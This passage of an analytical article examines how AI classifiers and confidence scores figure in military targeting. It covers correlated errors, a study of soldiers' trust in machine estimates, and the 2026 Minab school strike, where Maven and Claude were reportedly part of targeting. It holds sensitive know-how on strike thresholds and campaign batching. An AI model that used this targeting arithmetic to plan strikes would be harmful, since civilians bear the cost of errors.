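√(0.09 × n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]).

For 100 strikes, the standard deviation of the number of errors is 3 if the errors are independent and about 10 if their correlation is only 0.1. In the example with the decoy or faulty sensor, the correlation is 0.64 and the standard deviation is 24.

Tests may not reveal the danger. If the common cause never occurs in peacetime, developers will find that the calls to which the model assigns 90% probability are right 98% of the time. They may conclude that the model is underconfident and raise its probabilities.

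Striking in smaller groups limits the damage. If the army makes ten of its 100 strikes, checks the results before continuing and stops if most were wrongful, the bad campaign produces about eight wrongful strikes instead of 82. The average over all campaigns falls from ten to fewer than three. This requires quick and reliable reports of what each strike hit, and both sides often dispute these reports.

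### How soldiers use a machine's estimate

A person who reviews the model's output might catch some of its errors. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) tested how soldiers use a machine's estimate when they decide whether someone is an enemy. Thirty-six active-duty US soldiers took part in virtual reality, and the analysis covered 29 of them. A simulated soldier walked toward each participant from 50 or 75 meters away, wearing friendly camouflage, enemy camouflage or a blend of the two. Participants also had to watch nearby windows for a civilian.

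In one condition, the display only drew a box around the approaching soldier. In the others, it also showed the estimated chance that he was an enemy, as either a partly filled bar or a row of ten dots. The researchers expected the estimates to make participants more accurate, and the dots to work best. They found little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate. Participants misjudged 27% of soldiers even when the pattern was unblended.

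The display did seem to change which errors they made. The table gives the estimated share of wrong answers for unblended patterns.

| Display | "Enemy" wrong, near | "Friendly" wrong, near | "Enemy" wrong, far | "Friendly" wrong, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box only | 10% | 34% | 18% | 38% |
| Box and bar | 10% | 27% | 39% | 39% |
| Box and dots | 5% | 28% | 33% | 37% |

When the display showed only a box, participants were cautious about answering "enemy", so they were wrong less often when they gave that answer than when they answered "friendly". For distant soldiers, this caution disappeared when the display included an estimate. Gardony and colleagues infer that people trusted the machine more when they couldn't see well. In these results, participants also mistook more friendly soldiers for enemies when they trusted the machine more.

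The evidence is weak. For distant soldiers, the 95% interval for wrong "enemy" answers runs from 6% to 34% with only the box and from 20% to 47% with the dots, so the intervals overlap. The interval printed for the bar, 1% to 22%, doesn't contain its estimate of 39% and is probably a misprint. The machine's estimates also became more accurate as the soldier approached, so the experiment didn't test a display that kept showing high confidence when it was wrong. But if the pattern holds in combat, soldiers will rely on a classifier most when distance or bad weather makes its probabilities least reliable.

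A model's good record may also make its users less careful. *From Reliability to Fit* cites an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because its users stop paying attention. Suppose analysts catch 80% of the errors of a model that is wrong one time in five, but only 40% of the errors of a model that is wrong one time in ten. Then uncaught errors make up 4% of the first model's labels and 6% of the second's. These percentages are invented, and the article reports no new measurements of how quickly attention fades.

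Prediction sets don't fit the threshold rule directly, because they give no probability for the vehicle in question. A commander could still use them as a veto and forbid a strike whenever the set includes "ambulance". With 99% coverage for ambulances, about five of every 500 would get a set without that label and pass the veto. If 20 launchers also passed, about a fifth of the vehicles cleared for a strike would be ambulances. The coverage guarantee would no longer apply if ambulances in the new theater looked different from those in the calibration set.

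### The school in Minab

The strike on the elementary school in Minab on February 28, 2026, shows how an outdated record can cause an error that no confidence score reflects. Airwars (2026) identified by name at least 157 people killed in the strike, 123 of them children. Iranian officials had earlier put the toll at 168, and a local prosecutor lowered it to 156 in April.

People briefed on the military's preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026) that officers at US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had created the strike's coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had labeled the school a military target. Satellite images showed that the watchtowers near the building were gone. The school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls.

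An analyst wrote in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, according to press reports cited in a letter from 25 senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The analyst entered the remark in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. Others reviewed the site several times afterward, but nobody updated the database.

The Pentagon's target-development software also contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen writes in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed such warnings and approved the strikes. Two sources said they did so for "expediency".

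A perfectly calibrated classifier could have missed this error. Suppose software gives a 99% probability that a building in a new image is the one described in the target file. If the file is out of date, the building could be a school even though the match is correct. If one file in ten is out of date in this way, the chance that the building is a valid target is 0.99 × 0.9, or 89%, just below a 90% threshold. If one in four is out of date, the chance is 74%. An army would have to estimate this share by checking a random sample of files against recent images and other sources, because the classifier doesn't measure it.

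Such errors could be common. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that US target data in Syria in the mid-2010s were sometimes 10 or 20 years old. The main target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. If two programs take their labels from the same file, both can repeat its outdated entries, so their agreement is no evidence that the file is right.

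### What is known about AI's part

US forces used AI in the campaign. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that Maven suggested targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance while the military planned the attack. Claude powered part of the system. The New York Times describes a more limited role for Claude, saying it helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers but didn't directly create targets.

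This reporting doesn't establish that Maven or Claude proposed, ranked or located the school, or that anyone saw a confidence score for it. Investigators examined whether AI or other data-processing software was to blame, and officials told The New York Times that human error was more likely. A former senior defense official told The Washington Post that the United States had prepared targets in Iran for decades, and that it would be surprising if the site wasn't already on a list. But planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, and the Post couldn't establish whether the school was one of them.

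*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) says the Pentagon still hadn't released its findings on November 26. The article mentions reports that blamed over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings, but it doesn't explain what the AI did. AI may also have contributed indirectly, by producing more targets than people had time to check.

### Whether scores help when time is short

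Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". He also said the tools could reduce work that once took hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. In the remarks The Washington Post quotes, he does not compare error rates with and without the tools.

People also make terrible mistakes without such tools. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. O'Connor notes that investigators blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. In 1999 the United States, relying on outdated maps, bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Neither case shows that a confidence score would have helped, and in Belgrade, as in Minab, the underlying information was wrong.

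Air Force Times cites Pentagon data in which human analysts correctly identified 84% of objects and Maven about 60%. These figures compare people alone with software alone, but a commander needs to know how well hurried analysts do with and without the software. The virtual-reality experiment comes closer to testing that. Its participants took only 3.3 seconds on average to answer, and the machine's estimates made little difference to their accuracy.

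Fallible scores are easier to justify when they are used to decide what analysts look at first. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images contain targets and analysts have time to check 100. If they choose at random, they will find about five targets. If a model places half the targets in its top 100, they will find 25. This works even if the probabilities are miscalibrated, because only their order matters. Software can also flag doubtful targets. The Decoder mentions a proposal for software to compare target files with public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancies to a person.

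Critics reply that faster targeting leaves people too little time to check each target. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Maven and Claude to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. If checking a target takes half an hour, checking 1,000 takes 500 hours, or about 63 analysts working one eight-hour shift each. If 1% of the 13,000 strikes were wrongful, that would be 130 wrongful strikes.

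Three people familiar with the vetting process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been rechecked because of the operation's speed and scale. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Pentagon had also sharply cut an office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, according to WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*.

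Kane and Chaudhry consider the removal of many old barriers to adoption overdue, but they object that the Pentagon has increased the number of companies supplying advanced AI to its most highly classified networks from one to eight without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate their models. They also warn that operators may defer too much to articulate recommendations with precise coordinates.

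The bypassed warnings are the critics' best evidence, because commanders reportedly had a working check and skipped it to save time. But the account comes from anonymous sources, and the senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. If the senators are right, the commanders may have chosen to rush rather than been forced to by the software. None of these accounts compares error rates at different speeds, so they can't show how many mistakes the faster pace caused.

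Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. He thinks whether anyone checks the results afterward matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. In Minab, the military completed two stages of its usual damage assessment within a week. Cohen reports that by early July it still hadn't ordered the third, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official told CNN that the Pentagon's separate investigation was meant to replace that stage.
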